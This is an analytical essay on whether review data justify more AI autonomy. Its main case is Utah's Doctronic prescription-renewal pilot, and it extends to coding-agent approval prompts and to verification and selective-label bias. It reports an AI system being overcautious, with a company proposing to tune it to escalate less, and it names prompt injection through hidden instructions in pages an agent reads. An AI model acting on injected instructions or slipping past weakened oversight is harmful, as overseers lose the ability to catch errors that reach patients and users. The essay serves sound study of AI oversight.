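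A patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system checks the prescription against pharmacy records and asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies and recent illness. It can then renew the drug for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't change the dose or start a new drug. The system escalates the case to a physician if it is complicated or the information conflicts. The original list of permitted drugs had 192 entries in nine classes and no controlled substances.

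The contract sets out three phases of review:

| Phase | Cases | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 patients | Every renewal decision, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 patients | Every renewal decision, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month, plus a quarterly analysis of escalated cases |

The contract lists what Doctronic must measure in each phase, starting with how often the AI approves a request and how often physicians agree with the AI, but it sets no passing thresholds. In the original version, the move to phase 2 depended on the number of patients, not on how well the system had done with them.

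The state later changed this. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications now needs 250 filled prescriptions and the office's approval to move to phase 2. Seven months into the partnership, Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that the system was still in phase 1. The contract's original 12 months ended in October 2026, and any continuation needed a new decision by the office.

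Press accounts have described the phases differently. Fortune (2026) reported in January that the AI was prescribing with "no doctor required", although a physician had to approve every renewal then. Fierce Healthcare reported that Doctronic would check 10% of cases in phase 2, but the contract requires a review of all of them. Checking only 10% would greatly reduce the evidence from phase 2, as the arithmetic below shows.

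### The first five months

In May 2026, the state published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. The reviewing physician agreed with 91% of the recommendations to renew. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. A second physician then reviewed those cases, and at least one of the two physicians thought renewal was appropriate for 97% of all the recommendations to renew. Physicians judged 31% of the escalations overly cautious.

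The reviewers were physicians who work for Doctronic, which wants the promotion. Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small. The state has since started an independent review. The 9% still suggests that the first reviewers weren't approving everything automatically, but it doesn't show how many errors they missed.

The 97% agreement rate is weaker evidence than it looks, because the second physician reviewed only the recommendations that the first had questioned. Out of every 100 recommendations, the first physician approved 91 and questioned 9. The second physician approved about 6 of those 9, which leaves 3 that neither approved. This second review could only raise the agreement rate. If the second physicians had also reviewed the other 91 and questioned 5% of them, another four or five recommendations would have been disputed.

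The second physicians approved about two-thirds of the disputed recommendations, whereas the first physicians had approved 91% of all recommendations. The disputed cases were therefore probably harder than average, and the first physicians were probably right to question some of them.

Utah officials gave the medical board a more favourable reading, reporting in their *Healthcare AI* slides that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. That comparison is sensible, because a renewal that one doctor would question and another would approve isn't clearly an error. To measure it properly, two physicians would have to judge the same random cases separately, including those on which the first physician and the AI agreed. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*, the state now expects companies to publish their AI's disagreement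 rate next to a measured rate of disagreement between humans.

Even that comparison can overlook errors, because the physicians judged whether renewal was appropriate given the information the AI had gathered. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists what a patient's full medical record might add, including recent blood tests, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses and notes that another doctor had stopped the drug. Metformin is on Doctronic's list, and its safety depends on kidney function. If a patient's kidneys have deteriorated without the patient knowing, the AI may recommend renewal and both physicians may agree. The case would count as a success even though all three were wrong for the same reason.

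The memo recommends that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or take a free telehealth appointment, but let them decline both. It argues that pharmacists and telehealth services already renew prescriptions with limited information. But it concedes that a patient's history matters most in managing chronic disease, which is what the pilot does.

### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical board signed a letter asking for the program's immediate suspension. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, and that patients who keep renewing without reassessment can stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. The board also complained that it learned of the agreement only after the system went live.

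The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said the pilot already met the standard of care because physicians were still reviewing every refill decision. It added that Doctronic had to demonstrate consistent safety in phase 1 before starting phase 2, and that the office could change or cancel the pilot if the system didn't meet safety benchmarks.

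The state's reason for not suspending phase 1 is fair if the physicians review carefully, but it no longer applies once the system is promoted. Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) makes the longer-term objection that human review in designs like this becomes "episodic rather than continuous".

The state did act on some specific concerns. Members of the medical and pharmacy boards had worried about several drugs on the list, including flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. The memo proposed removing it, and the office has since removed both flecainide and butalbital, a headache drug. For the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban and the antiplatelet drug clopidogrel, the memo proposed asking about bleeding, new interacting drugs and planned procedures before each refill, and sending any "yes" to a physician. These changes came from clinical knowledge. The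 agreement data would have taken a very long time to reveal a problem with a single drug, as the next calculation shows.

### What a clean record in 250 cases would prove

Suppose phase 1 had gone perfectly, with no wrong renewals in 250. The true error rate could still be above zero, because a system that makes occasional mistakes will sometimes get through 250 cases without one. If each renewal has a probability *p* of being wrong, and errors occur independently, the chance of no errors in *n* cases is

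(1 − *p*)ⁿ

The usual upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. Any higher error rate would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*

For 250 cases the bound is about 1.2%, so a phase 1 with no errors would be compatible with up to 12 wrong renewals per 1,000. To lower the bound to 0.1%, Doctronic would need about 3,000 cases without an error.

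The bound is worse in the pilot for two reasons. First, the contract counts patients who go through the system, not renewals. If 28% of the cases are escalated, 250 patients with one request each yield only about 180 recommended renewals, and the bound rises to 1.7%. Second, the formula assumes that reviewers notice every error. If they notice half, a record with no overrides is compatible with an error rate twice as high.

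The third problem is the variety of drugs. The 250 patients average about 1.3 per drug across 192 drugs. Even if every drug were equally popular, chance would leave about 52 with no patients. Real demand is probably concentrated on a few common drugs, which would leave even more with none. A clean record mostly on blood pressure tablets is weak evidence about performance on blood thinners.

The amended rule is an improvement. If the medication groups are the nine classes in the drug list, the system now needs 2,250 prescriptions to get every group into phase 2. The class of blood thinners and antiplatelet drugs has five members, so 250 prescriptions would average 50 per drug. With no errors, the upper bound on the error rate for one of those drugs would be about 6%. The cardiovascular class has about 40 members, which gives about six prescriptions per drug and a bound of roughly 40%. The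 rule works best for small groups of drugs with similar risks. It also counts prescriptions rather than patients, so three renewals for one patient can count three times, even though an undetected kidney problem could make all three wrong.

Phase 2 would provide much stronger evidence. At the early approval rate, 1,000 patients would yield about 720 renewals. If physicians review all 720 and find nothing wrong, the bound on the error rate is about 0.4%. If they check only 10%, the share Fierce Healthcare reported, and find nothing wrong in those 72 renewals, the bound is about 4%. However, any error physicians find in phase 2 is in a prescription that has already gone out.

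### Later evidence favours loosening

In phase 3, physicians would see a small sample of the renewals and many more of the escalated cases. Suppose Doctronic receives 1,000 requests in the next month and the rates from the first five months hold. The system escalates 280 requests and approves the other 720. Physicians judge 31% of the escalations, about 87 cases, overly cautious. If 1% of the approvals are wrong, about seven patients get a renewal they shouldn't have.

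A 5% sample of the 720 approvals is 36 cases. It would contain 0.36 errors on average and has a 70% chance of containing none. Even a 10% sample has a 48% chance of containing none.

| From 1,000 requests | Cases | Cases physicians see | Expected findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalations that were overly cautious | 87 | 87 | 87 |
| Approvals that were wrong | 7.2 | 0.36 | 0.36 or fewer |

This assumes that physicians assess every escalated case. A month's report would then typically list dozens of reasons to loosen the system and none to tighten it. This imbalance would remain even if all the physicians' judgements were correct, because it comes from reviewing all of the escalated cases and a twentieth of the others.

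Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more medications after the findings that it was overly cautious. Suppose a change releases all 87 overly cautious escalations but also a tenth of the 193 that physicians thought appropriate. Approvals rise from 720 to about 826, and 26 or 27 of them are wrong. The error rate more than triples, to 3.2%. A 5% sample would be about 41 cases. About a quarter of the time it would contain no errors, and the company would see fewer escalations and faster service without detecting the increase in errors.

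The state appears to see the risk. In its data sheet, as quoted by TechTarget, it calls overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and says of reducing it, "we aren't rushing to see that happen". The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy also says it writes its agreements so that companies gain nothing by escalating less. The Doctronic contract doesn't fit that description very well, because two of its benchmarks, the AI's approval rate and the time from request to renewal, would improve if the system escalated less.

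The 87 unnecessary escalations could also do real harm, because an escalation may delay or discourage patients, and some patients who can't get a renewal stop taking their medication. But the trade-off depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, as it did with alert thresholds, and a count of findings doesn't measure that. If a wrong approval is 20 times as harmful as an unnecessary escalation, the seven wrong approvals do more harm than the 87 unnecessary escalations.

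Complaints and injuries are another source of evidence, and the contract requires Doctronic to report any it hears of. About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published a status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident, and Doctronic had rated the disagreements between its system and its clinicians as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. This is mildly reassuring about phase 1, when physicians were approving every prescription, but it isn't evidence about how patients would fare without that approval.

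### What a 97% approval rate can justify for a coding agent

Coding agents raise the same question on a much larger scale. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, can ask the user before it runs a command, but users can let some or all commands run without asking. If a company's programmers approve 97% of a few thousand permission prompts, the company might wonder whether the prompts are still necessary.

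Programmers may have approved some bad commands, but those run with or without the prompt. If the company drops the prompt, the only additional bad commands that run are those programmers would have refused, and with a 97% approval rate those are at most 3% of the total.

Reviewer time gives a rough test of whether approval prompts are worth keeping. Suppose each prompt takes five seconds, so 1,000 prompts take about 83 minutes, and reviewers refuse 30 of them. If all 30 refusals were right, each took just under three minutes of reviewer time. The prompts are worth keeping if the average refused command would have taken longer than that to fix. Since one deleted database could take days to fix, a 97% approval rate alone is a poor argument for approving everything automatically.

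It could be a good argument for approving some things automatically. Here is an invented breakdown of the same 1,000 commands:

| Type of command | Prompts | Refusals | Approval rate | Attention per refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading files and running tests | 900 | 6 | 99.3% | 12.5 minutes |
| Deleting data, installing software or sending data elsewhere | 100 | 24 | 76% | 21 seconds |
| All commands | 1,000 | 30 | 97% | 2.8 minutes |

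Dropping the prompts for the first type would save 75 of the 83 minutes but lose 6 of the 30 refusals. Programmers refuse almost a quarter of the second type of command, and those prompts take only 8 minutes. The overall approval rate of 97% is therefore not accurate for either type. Utah's decision to promote medication groups separately follows the same reasoning.

The test has limits. Some refusals only mean that the programmer preferred another way of doing the job, so the log overstates what the prompts prevent. A harmless-looking command can also be part of a harmful sequence, as when an agent reads a password file and later uploads it. And once the prompts are gone, people may start giving the agent longer tasks or access to more important systems, in which case the old refusals will no longer be a good guide to what the prompts would have caught.

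A large number of prompts can also give a false sense of certainty. If 1,000 commands come from 20 tasks, they are closer to 20 independent cases than to 1,000, because an early misunderstanding can affect every later command in the task. If all 20 tasks are free of errors, the 95% upper bound on the share of tasks that go wrong is about 14%. If the 1,000 commands were independent and free of errors, the upper bound on the share of commands that go wrong would be 0.3%.

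Someone can attack an agent by hiding instructions in a web page or file that it will read. Ordinary work may include very few such attacks, in which case even thousands of approvals would provide almost no evidence of how the agent responds to them. Similarly, ordinary use of Doctronic had produced no serious incidents, but outside testers found potential vulnerabilities to deliberate manipulation by users.

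After promotion, the company no longer has refusals to count and has to rely on interruptions, where a user stops the agent in the middle of its work. The two rates aren't comparable, because users are asked about each command they refuse, but to interrupt they have to be watching and notice a problem unprompted. A programmer who used to approve commands one at a time and now watches the whole task might interrupt more often even though the agent hasn't got worse. A programmer who has stepped away won't interrupt at all. Before a company treats few interruptions as grounds for further promotion, it should find out how often anyone was watching.

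An alternative is to replace the user's approval with an automatic check that blocks dangerous commands. The check could well be safer than a tired programmer, but the approval rate isn't evidence that it is. The company would need to compare the share of dangerous commands that the check and the programmers each stop, which it could measure by planting the same dangerous commands among those each reviews.

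### What a promotion rule must specify

Utah has since set numerical pass marks for some other companies. Legion Health's AI renews psychiatric drugs, and a fact sheet from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy gives its requirements. Physicians must agree with it on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. That means at most 4 disagreements in the first stage and at most 9 in the second. The chance of passing depends on how often physicians would disagree with the system in the long run:

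| Long-run disagreement rate | Chance of passing with 250 cases | Chance of passing with 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89% | 46% |
| 2% | 44% | Under 1% |
| 3% | 13% | Practically zero |

The first test is weak because a system with a disagreement rate of 2%, just too high to meet the standard, has a 44% chance of passing. If it could try again with new cases after each failure, its chance of passing within three attempts would be 82%. The second test is much better at stopping such a system, but by then its prescriptions are going out before anyone reviews them. A promotion rule should therefore set the number of attempts a system gets or require a larger sample each time.

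It also has to define agreement. Doctronic's 91% and 97% would both fail Legion's first test. For pilots in which AI diagnoses and treats a few simple conditions, such as mild acne, the state requires at least 95% agreement. Doctronic would fail that requirement with the 91% based on the first physician's judgement, but pass with the 97% that includes disputed cases in which a second physician sided with the AI. Anyone who chooses between the two measures after seeing the results is effectively deciding whether to promote the system.

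A pass mark can also be too high. If two physicians working separately would agree on only 91% of renewals, a competent doctor in the AI's place would fail a 98% test. The AI could pass only if easier cases were selected or reviewers deferred to it. Legion's narrower range of drugs may make 98% realistic, but the mark should be based on a measured rate of disagreement between physicians. It should also treat dangerous errors separately, since one missed warning sign matters more than several requests for another blood test. The pilots for simple conditions do this by requiring the AI to catch every "hard stop", a sign that obliges it to hand the patient to a person.

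Besides the pass mark, a usable promotion rule would settle these points before the first case:

- **The scope.** It names the drugs, commands or other actions that would be promoted, and each group needs its own evidence.
- **The count.** It sets a minimum number of cases in which the system acted or proposed to act. Escalated cases don't count towards it.
- **The reviewers.** At least some should be independent of the company, judge without seeing the AI's recommendation, and have information that the AI lacked.
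- **The error rate.** The upper bound has to be below a stated limit. If the limit is 0.5%, a group needs about 600 approvals without an error, and more if reviewers find any.
- **The evidence for loosening.** Findings of overcaution can prompt a proposed change, but the company has to test the change on cases that physicians thought the system was right to escalate.

The sixth point is who decides when to increase autonomy. In Utah, the office must approve the move to phase 2. This is better than automatic promotion after a set number of cases, but the office depends largely on data that the company supplies.

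### What a demotion rule must specify

The Doctronic contract has no rule for returning to an earlier phase. If the company fails to meet its obligations, the state can ask for more detailed reports and a plan to fix the problem, and if the plan isn't good enough, the agreement is void. Either side can also end the agreement at any time. But officials may hesitate to shut down a whole program over a handful of doubtful renewals, and returning one group of drugs to phase 1 would be a much easier decision.

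The newer pilots for simple conditions do have such a rule. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, a company must report a critical system failure, a data breach or a severe adverse event within 24 hours, which immediately pauses the autonomous part of the service and returns it to full physician review. This trigger is clear and fast, but it responds only to events that someone notices and connects to the AI. A patient's year on the wrong dose may never lead to a report.

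Demotion therefore also needs a trigger based on the monthly sample, and small samples make this difficult. Suppose Doctronic had to return to full review whenever physicians found two or more errors among 36 sampled renewals. If 1% of renewals were wrong, the rule would trigger by chance in about 5% of months, giving a 46% chance of at least one demotion in a year. If the error rate rose to 5%, the rule would trigger in only 54% of months, and at 720 approvals a month, patients would receive about 36 wrong renewals monthly. Requiring only one error would raise the trigger rate to 84% of months at the 5% error rate, but also to 30% of months at the 1% rate.

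A larger sample would help. With 200 cases a month and a trigger of five errors, the 1% system would be demoted in about 5% of months and the 5% system in about 97%. But 200 cases is 28% of renewals, well above the contract's 5–10%. After promotion, the company could start by reviewing 28% and reduce that share gradually, instead of dropping from full review to 5% in one step.

The rule must also give someone the authority to demote the system without first proving what went wrong, and the organisation must keep enough reviewers to return to full review. Someone also has to recheck recent decisions of the same kind, because at a 5% sampling rate each error found represents about 20 made. The system should have to pass on new cases before it is promoted again, since the old ones include those that earned its first promotion.

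## Why escalated cases misrepresent the rest

Under the Utah contract, physicians would always check at least 5% of the renewals the AI approves. Many organisations check none of the cases their systems handle alone, so they have to judge the whole system by the escalated cases.

Suppose an insurer's software screens 10,000 claims for fraud, escalates 1,000 to investigators and pays the other 9,000. 300 of the escalated claims and 180 of the paid claims need action, but nobody at the insurer knows about the 180. In this invented example, the investigators are always right, which separates the effect of selection from that of careless reviewing.

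| | Needed action | Needed no action | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated and reviewed | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Unescalated | 180 | 8,820 | 9,000 |
| Total | 480 | 9,520 | 10,000 |

The insurer's log contains only the first row. An analyst who calculates the usual measures from that row gets one of them right:

| | From reviewed cases | From all cases |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 30% | 30% |
| Recall | 100% | 62.5% |
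| Specificity | 0% | 92.6% |

Precision is correct because it concerns only escalated claims. Recall comes out at 100% because the only fraud in the log is fraud that the software caught. Specificity comes out at 0% because every harmless claim in the log was a false alarm. Any system whose reviewers see only what it escalates would get the same recall and specificity, however good or bad it was.

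The log would also look the same if the software had missed no fraud at all, or five times as much:

| Claims missed | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 92.8% |
| 180 | 62.5% | 92.6% |
| 900 | 25% | 92.0% |

Specificity hardly changes because most claims are harmless. If the insurer assumed that every unescalated claim was fine, it would estimate specificity about right, but it would estimate recall at 100%.

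### A formula for the bias

Let *Y* be 1 if a case needs action and 0 if it doesn't, and let *R* be 1 if someone reviewed the case and 0 otherwise. P(*R*) is the share of cases reviewed. The product *RY* is 1 only for reviewed cases that need action, so the mean of *Y* among reviewed cases is

E[*Y* | *R* = 1] = E[*RY*] / P(*R*)

The covariance of *R* and *Y* measures how far review and need for action go together. By definition,

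Cov(*R*, *Y*) = E[*RY*] − P(*R*)·E[*Y*]

Dividing by P(*R*) gives

E[*Y* | *R* = 1] − E[*Y*] = Cov(*R*, *Y*) / P(*R*)

The left side is the bias, which is the mean among reviewed cases minus the mean among all cases. For the insurer, E[*RY*] is 300/10,000, or 0.03, and P(*R*)·E[*Y*] is 0.1 × 0.048, or 0.0048. The covariance is therefore 0.0252, and dividing it by P(*R*), which is 0.1, gives a bias of 0.252. Subtracting the 4.8% of all claims that need action from the 30% of reviewed claims that do gives the same result. Someone who applied the 30% rate to all 10,000 claims would expect 3,000 to need action, but only 480 do.

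The formula doesn't include the total number of cases, so with 10 million claims in the same proportions, the bias would still be 25.2 percentage points. The insurer would probably trust the result more, though. The FDA's guidance on studies of diagnostic tests also states that adding subjects does not reduce bias. The bias disappears if the covariance is zero, as it is on average when cases are selected for review at random.

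*Y* can also stand for something else, such as the money at stake or whether the system made a mistake. The insurer's software was wrong about 700 of the 1,000 reviewed claims but only 880 of all 10,000. Its error rate is therefore 70% in the log but 8.8% overall, even though the log contains none of its misses.

### Verification bias

Medical researchers have studied this problem for decades. They measure a diagnostic test's accuracy by comparing its results with those of a more reliable check, called the reference standard. That check is often invasive or expensive, so doctors order it mainly for patients whose test result was abnormal. Checking some results more often than others distorts the measured accuracy, an error called verification bias.

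Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give the example of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose PSA is above a threshold such as 4 ng/ml, so there is little information about cancer in men whose PSA is below it.

Doctors usually check a few patients with normal results too, which makes the distortion harder to spot than when recall comes out at exactly 100%. Cronin and Vickers describe a hypothetical study in which 500 patients have a scan for cancer. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, and 5 of those have cancer. Among the biopsied patients, the scan has a sensitivity of 91% (50 of 55) and a specificity of 58% (35 of 60).

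But the 40 biopsied patients with normal scans represent all 400 patients with normal scans. If cancer is as common in the patients who skipped the biopsy as in biopsied patients with the same scan result, about 67 of the 100 abnormal scans and 50 of the 400 normal ones are from people with cancer. Sensitivity is then 57% and specificity 91%. By these estimates, the scan is mediocre at finding cancer and good at clearing healthy people, the reverse of how it had seemed.

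Researchers also call this referral bias or work-up bias. The review *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* distinguishes it from differential verification, where everyone is checked but not with the same test. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* gives an example from a study of lung scans for blood clots. Of 131 patients with normal or near-normal scans, 57 had the reference test, an X-ray of the blood vessels. For the other 74, the researchers relied on the absence of any evidence of a clot during follow-up.

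An insurer does much the same if it counts paid claims as honest because nobody has complained. Investigators look for fraud only in the escalated claims, so fraud in the rest goes undetected unless someone happens to notice it. Relying on complaints may work tolerably for stolen bank cards, because their owners notice, but a false insurance claim has no victim except the insurer.

### Selective labels

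With selective labels, an earlier decision determines which cases have a known outcome. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) illustrates this with bail, where a judge must release a defendant for the court to find out whether they would miss a hearing. *Inference on High Dimensional Selective Labeling Models* (2024) writes the judge's decision as *D* and the outcome as *Y*, where *Y* is 0 or 1 when *D* = 1 and missing otherwise.

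A model trained on such data estimates something narrower than its users probably think. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) describes it as estimating P(*Y* | *X*, *D* = 1) instead of P(*Y* | *X*), where *X* is the information recorded about the person. The model predicts how defendants with a given record behave if a judge has already thought them safe to release, so it may be much too optimistic about defendants with the same record whom judges detained.

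With verification bias, reviewers can still go back and check the cases they skipped. A biopsy would usually show whether a patient with a normal scan has cancer, and an insurer can reopen a paid claim. But nobody can look up how a detained defendant would have behaved if released. To observe outcomes for such defendants, a court would have to release people it would otherwise detain.

The bias can run in either direction. Doctors check the patients who seem ill, so illness is more common among checked patients than among all patients. Judges release the defendants who seem safe, so misconduct is probably less common among released defendants than it would be if everyone were released. In the formula, the covariance is positive for the patients and negative for the defendants.

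Override logs can contain both problems. If a doctor overrides a bleeding warning, the hospital can see whether the patient bled, but if the doctor heeds the warning and switches drugs, nobody learns whether the original prescription would have done harm. A programmer who refuses an agent's command usually doesn't find out what the command would have done. These outcomes are missing even though someone reviewed every case.

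Selective labels can affect most of a dataset. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, studied 2,497 patients treated after cardiac arrest. For 1,429 of them (57%), doctors had withdrawn or limited life support, or another fatal complication had occurred, so nobody could observe whether the patient would have recovered with continued treatment. Earlier researchers often labeled such patients as not recovering. According to Shen and colleagues, a model trained on those labels largely learns when doctors tend to stop treatment.

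For each of the 1,429 patients, three to five experts estimated the chance that the patient would have regained consciousness and left hospital alive. Shen and colleagues treat these estimates as informed guesses. They found that models could rank patients with known outcomes about equally well yet give quite different predictions for those with unknown outcomes, which testing only on known outcomes would not have revealed.

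### How a case gets selected

Recorded data can correct the bias only under two conditions. The first is that the unreviewed cases are "missing at random", meaning that among cases that look the same in the record, reviewed and unreviewed cases are equally likely to need action. Despite the name, review doesn't have to be random. In the scan example, the condition holds if the scan result alone influenced who had a biopsy, even though patients with abnormal scans were far more likely to have one.

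The second condition is overlap, which requires every kind of case to have some chance of review. Without it, some kinds of case are never reviewed, so nobody knows the correct answer for any of them.

| What decides whether a case is reviewed | Missing at random? | Overlap? | Correctable from recorded data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system's score | Yes, given the score | Not with a strict threshold | Only if people also reviewed some low-scoring cases |
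| A person who knows facts missing from the record | No | Perhaps | No, without further assumptions |
| Disagreement between system and person | Yes, given both answers | No | Only if people also checked some agreements |

**Selection by score.** The insurer's software escalates every claim above the threshold and none below it. Claims with the same score are therefore either all reviewed or all unreviewed, which satisfies the first condition trivially. But the insurer has no reviewed claims with low scores, so it would have to guess their fraud rate from the trend among higher scores. *ROC curves and nonrandom data* (Cook, 2016) shows how to do this, assuming that scores and underlying risk follow a joint bell curve. The paper notes that the US tax agency selects returns for audit with a predictive model. The method recovered the right answer in the paper's simulations, but they were built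 to satisfy the assumption.

Cook's simulations also show how selection distorts the AUC (the chance that a system scores a random case needing action above a random harmless one). One simulated system had an AUC of 0.83 on a random sample. When Cook tested it on only the half of cases it had scored highest, the AUC fell to 0.72 because this removed the easy comparisons with low-scoring cases. When an unrelated but equally accurate system picked the test cases, the AUC rose to 0.94 because harmless cases that the second system rated as risky usually had low scores from the first.

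This second result comes from an extreme set-up in which the two systems together account for nearly all of the outcome. Still, an organisation should be wary of comparing its current system with a rival on cases the current one escalated, because this could make the current system look worse than it is and the rival look better.

**Selection by a person.** Suppose another 1,000 claims have identical scores and records. Claims handlers phone the claimants and refer the 100 who sound evasive to investigators, who find that 40 need action. Of the other 900, 45 need action. An analyst who assumes that the outcomes of the unreferred claims are missing at random applies the 40% rate to all 1,000 and expects 400 to need action, when the true number is 85. The analyst can't detect the error from the records, because nobody wrote down how the claimants sounded.

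This error grows as the handlers' judgement improves. In Allegheny County, for instance, hotline workers had heard the calls, so an analyst with only the administrative records can't fully reconstruct why they investigated one family and not another. Shen and colleagues make a similar point about cardiac arrest, where doctors may base decisions to stop treatment on things they see at the bedside but don't record.

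*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) considers a judge who sees more than the record contains. In that situation, it derives a range of possible answers for some ways of counting errors. It gets exact answers only by assuming both conditions. Differences between decision-makers can narrow the range, as they did for the bail judges, but *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) calls the assumptions needed for an exact answer overly strong.

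An organisation with little expert time might ask a senior reviewer to look only at cases where the system and the first reviewer disagreed. Both answers are on record, so the selection depends only on recorded information. But cases where the two agreed never get a second review, so any mistakes the system and the first reviewer share stay hidden.

### Discrepant analysis

Laboratories have long evaluated new tests with a method called discrepant analysis. They run the new test and an older one on every sample, and use a third test to decide which was right when the two disagree. They assume that both are right whenever they agree. Many researchers had used the method to evaluate DNA tests for chlamydia by the time Hadgu criticised it in *The Discrepancy in Discrepant Analysis* (1996).

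Reviewing only escalated cases can mislead. Suppose a system and a human reader each make the same 1,000 yes-or-no decisions. They agree on 900, and a perfect referee decides the other 100.

| | Cases | System right | Reader right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree, both right | 860 | 860 | 860 |
| Agree, both wrong | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Disagree, system right | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Disagree, reader right | 40 | 0 | 40 |
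| Total | 1,000 | 920 | 900 |

Discrepant analysis counts all 900 agreements as correct and adds the 60 disputes that the system won, so it puts the system's accuracy at 96% when the true figure is 92%. It also overstates the reader's accuracy, at 94% instead of 90%.

The disputed cases alone are enough to show that the system made 20 fewer mistakes than the reader, but not how much better it is in relative terms. It made a third fewer mistakes than the reader in those cases (40 against 60), but only a fifth fewer across all cases (80 against 100).

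Under this method, automation bias can also raise a system's measured accuracy, even when an expert carefully checks every dispute. Suppose the reader gets tired and adopts the system's answer in half of the disputes, regardless of which was right. The reader and the system now agree on 950 cases, 60 of them wrongly, and the system is right in 30 of the remaining 50 disputes. Its measured accuracy rises to 98%, although it is still right 92% of the time.

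In an example from the FDA's guidance, a new test and an older one agree on 211 of 220 patients, or 95.9%. The reference standard then shows that the new test is right in 8 of the 9 disputes, which raises the apparent agreement to 99.5%. But both tests are wrong for 7 of the 211 patients on whom they agree, including 6 who have the condition. The new test's sensitivity appears to be 98% in the revised results (45 of 46), but it is actually 86.3% (44 of 51).

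Even settling the disputes by coin flip would raise the apparent agreement, because only the disputed cases can change. In the example with 1,000 cases, coin flips would settle about 50 disputes in the system's favor and raise its score from 90% to 95%. The second review in the Doctronic pilot was open to the same objection.

According to the FDA, there is no valid way to estimate a diagnostic test's sensitivity and specificity by rechecking only the cases where it disagrees with the comparison test, even if the recheck is always right. At least a sample of the cases where the two tests agree must be rechecked too. *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* found that rechecking only the disagreements usually makes the test look more accurate than it is.

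The practice continues anyway. In October 2026, *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* reported that one agreement rate had "improved" to 95.3% after extra testing of the disputed results. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel*, from the same month, was more careful. A third test agreed with the new system in 55 of 86 disputes, but the researchers left their results unchanged, partly because they had run that test only on disputes.

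### How large the bias is in medicine

Heart scans provide some of the best evidence on the size of verification bias. Doctors use them to decide who needs coronary angiography, an invasive X-ray examination that serves as the reference standard for blocked heart arteries. Two studies calculated a scan's accuracy from the patients who had angiography, then adjusted it to represent everyone scanned:

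| | Nuclear heart scan | Exercise ultrasound, men | Exercise ultrasound, women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients scanned | 14,273 | 1,965 | 1,714 |
| Patients who had angiography | 1,853 | 244 | 96 |
| Sensitivity, those with angiography | 98% | 78% | 79% |
| Sensitivity, adjusted | 65% or 67% | 42% | 32% |

The nuclear scan figures come from *Effects of adjustment for referral bias on the sensitivity and specificity* (2002). The study resembles the insurer's situation because 95% of the patients who had angiography had abnormal scans. Specificity among them was 13%, and it rose to 67% or 75% after adjustment, depending on which of two formulas was used. Before adjustment, an abnormal scan was only 1.1 times as likely in someone with the disease as in someone without it, so the scan looked almost useless. After adjustment, the ratio was 2.0 or 2.7.

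*Sex and test verification bias* (1997) shows that selection can also hide a difference between groups. Among patients who had angiography, the ultrasound test seemed equally sensitive in men and women. After adjustment, it appeared to miss about two-thirds of the women with the disease, compared with 58% of the men. An organisation that reviews only escalated cases could similarly miss a difference in how well its system works for different groups.

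The adjusted figures aren't reliable either, because they depend on something like the missing-at-random condition, and doctors have reasons besides the scan to order angiography. If they refer patients who have normal scans but worrying symptoms, those patients are probably sicker than others with normal scans. Scaling up from them would then overstate the number of cases the scan missed and make the adjusted sensitivity too low. The true sensitivity of the nuclear scan may well lie between 65% and 98%.

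Checking people with normal results directly gives more convincing evidence. *Investigating the prostate specific antigen, body mass index and age relationship* reports that biopsies in a prostate cancer prevention trial found cancer in 17% of men with a PSA below 3 ng/ml. In a screening programme with that threshold, these men's PSA would not have led to a biopsy. The 17% overstates how many men needed treatment, though, because biopsies also find small cancers that might never cause harm.

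Adjustment doesn't always change sensitivity. In *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*, it raised the specificity of several prostate screening tests but left their sensitivity about the same. Men in that study had a biopsy if either their imaging or their PSA was positive, so a cancer that one test missed could still be found through another. But men who were negative on every test had no biopsy, so the result is weak evidence about cancers that all the tests missed.

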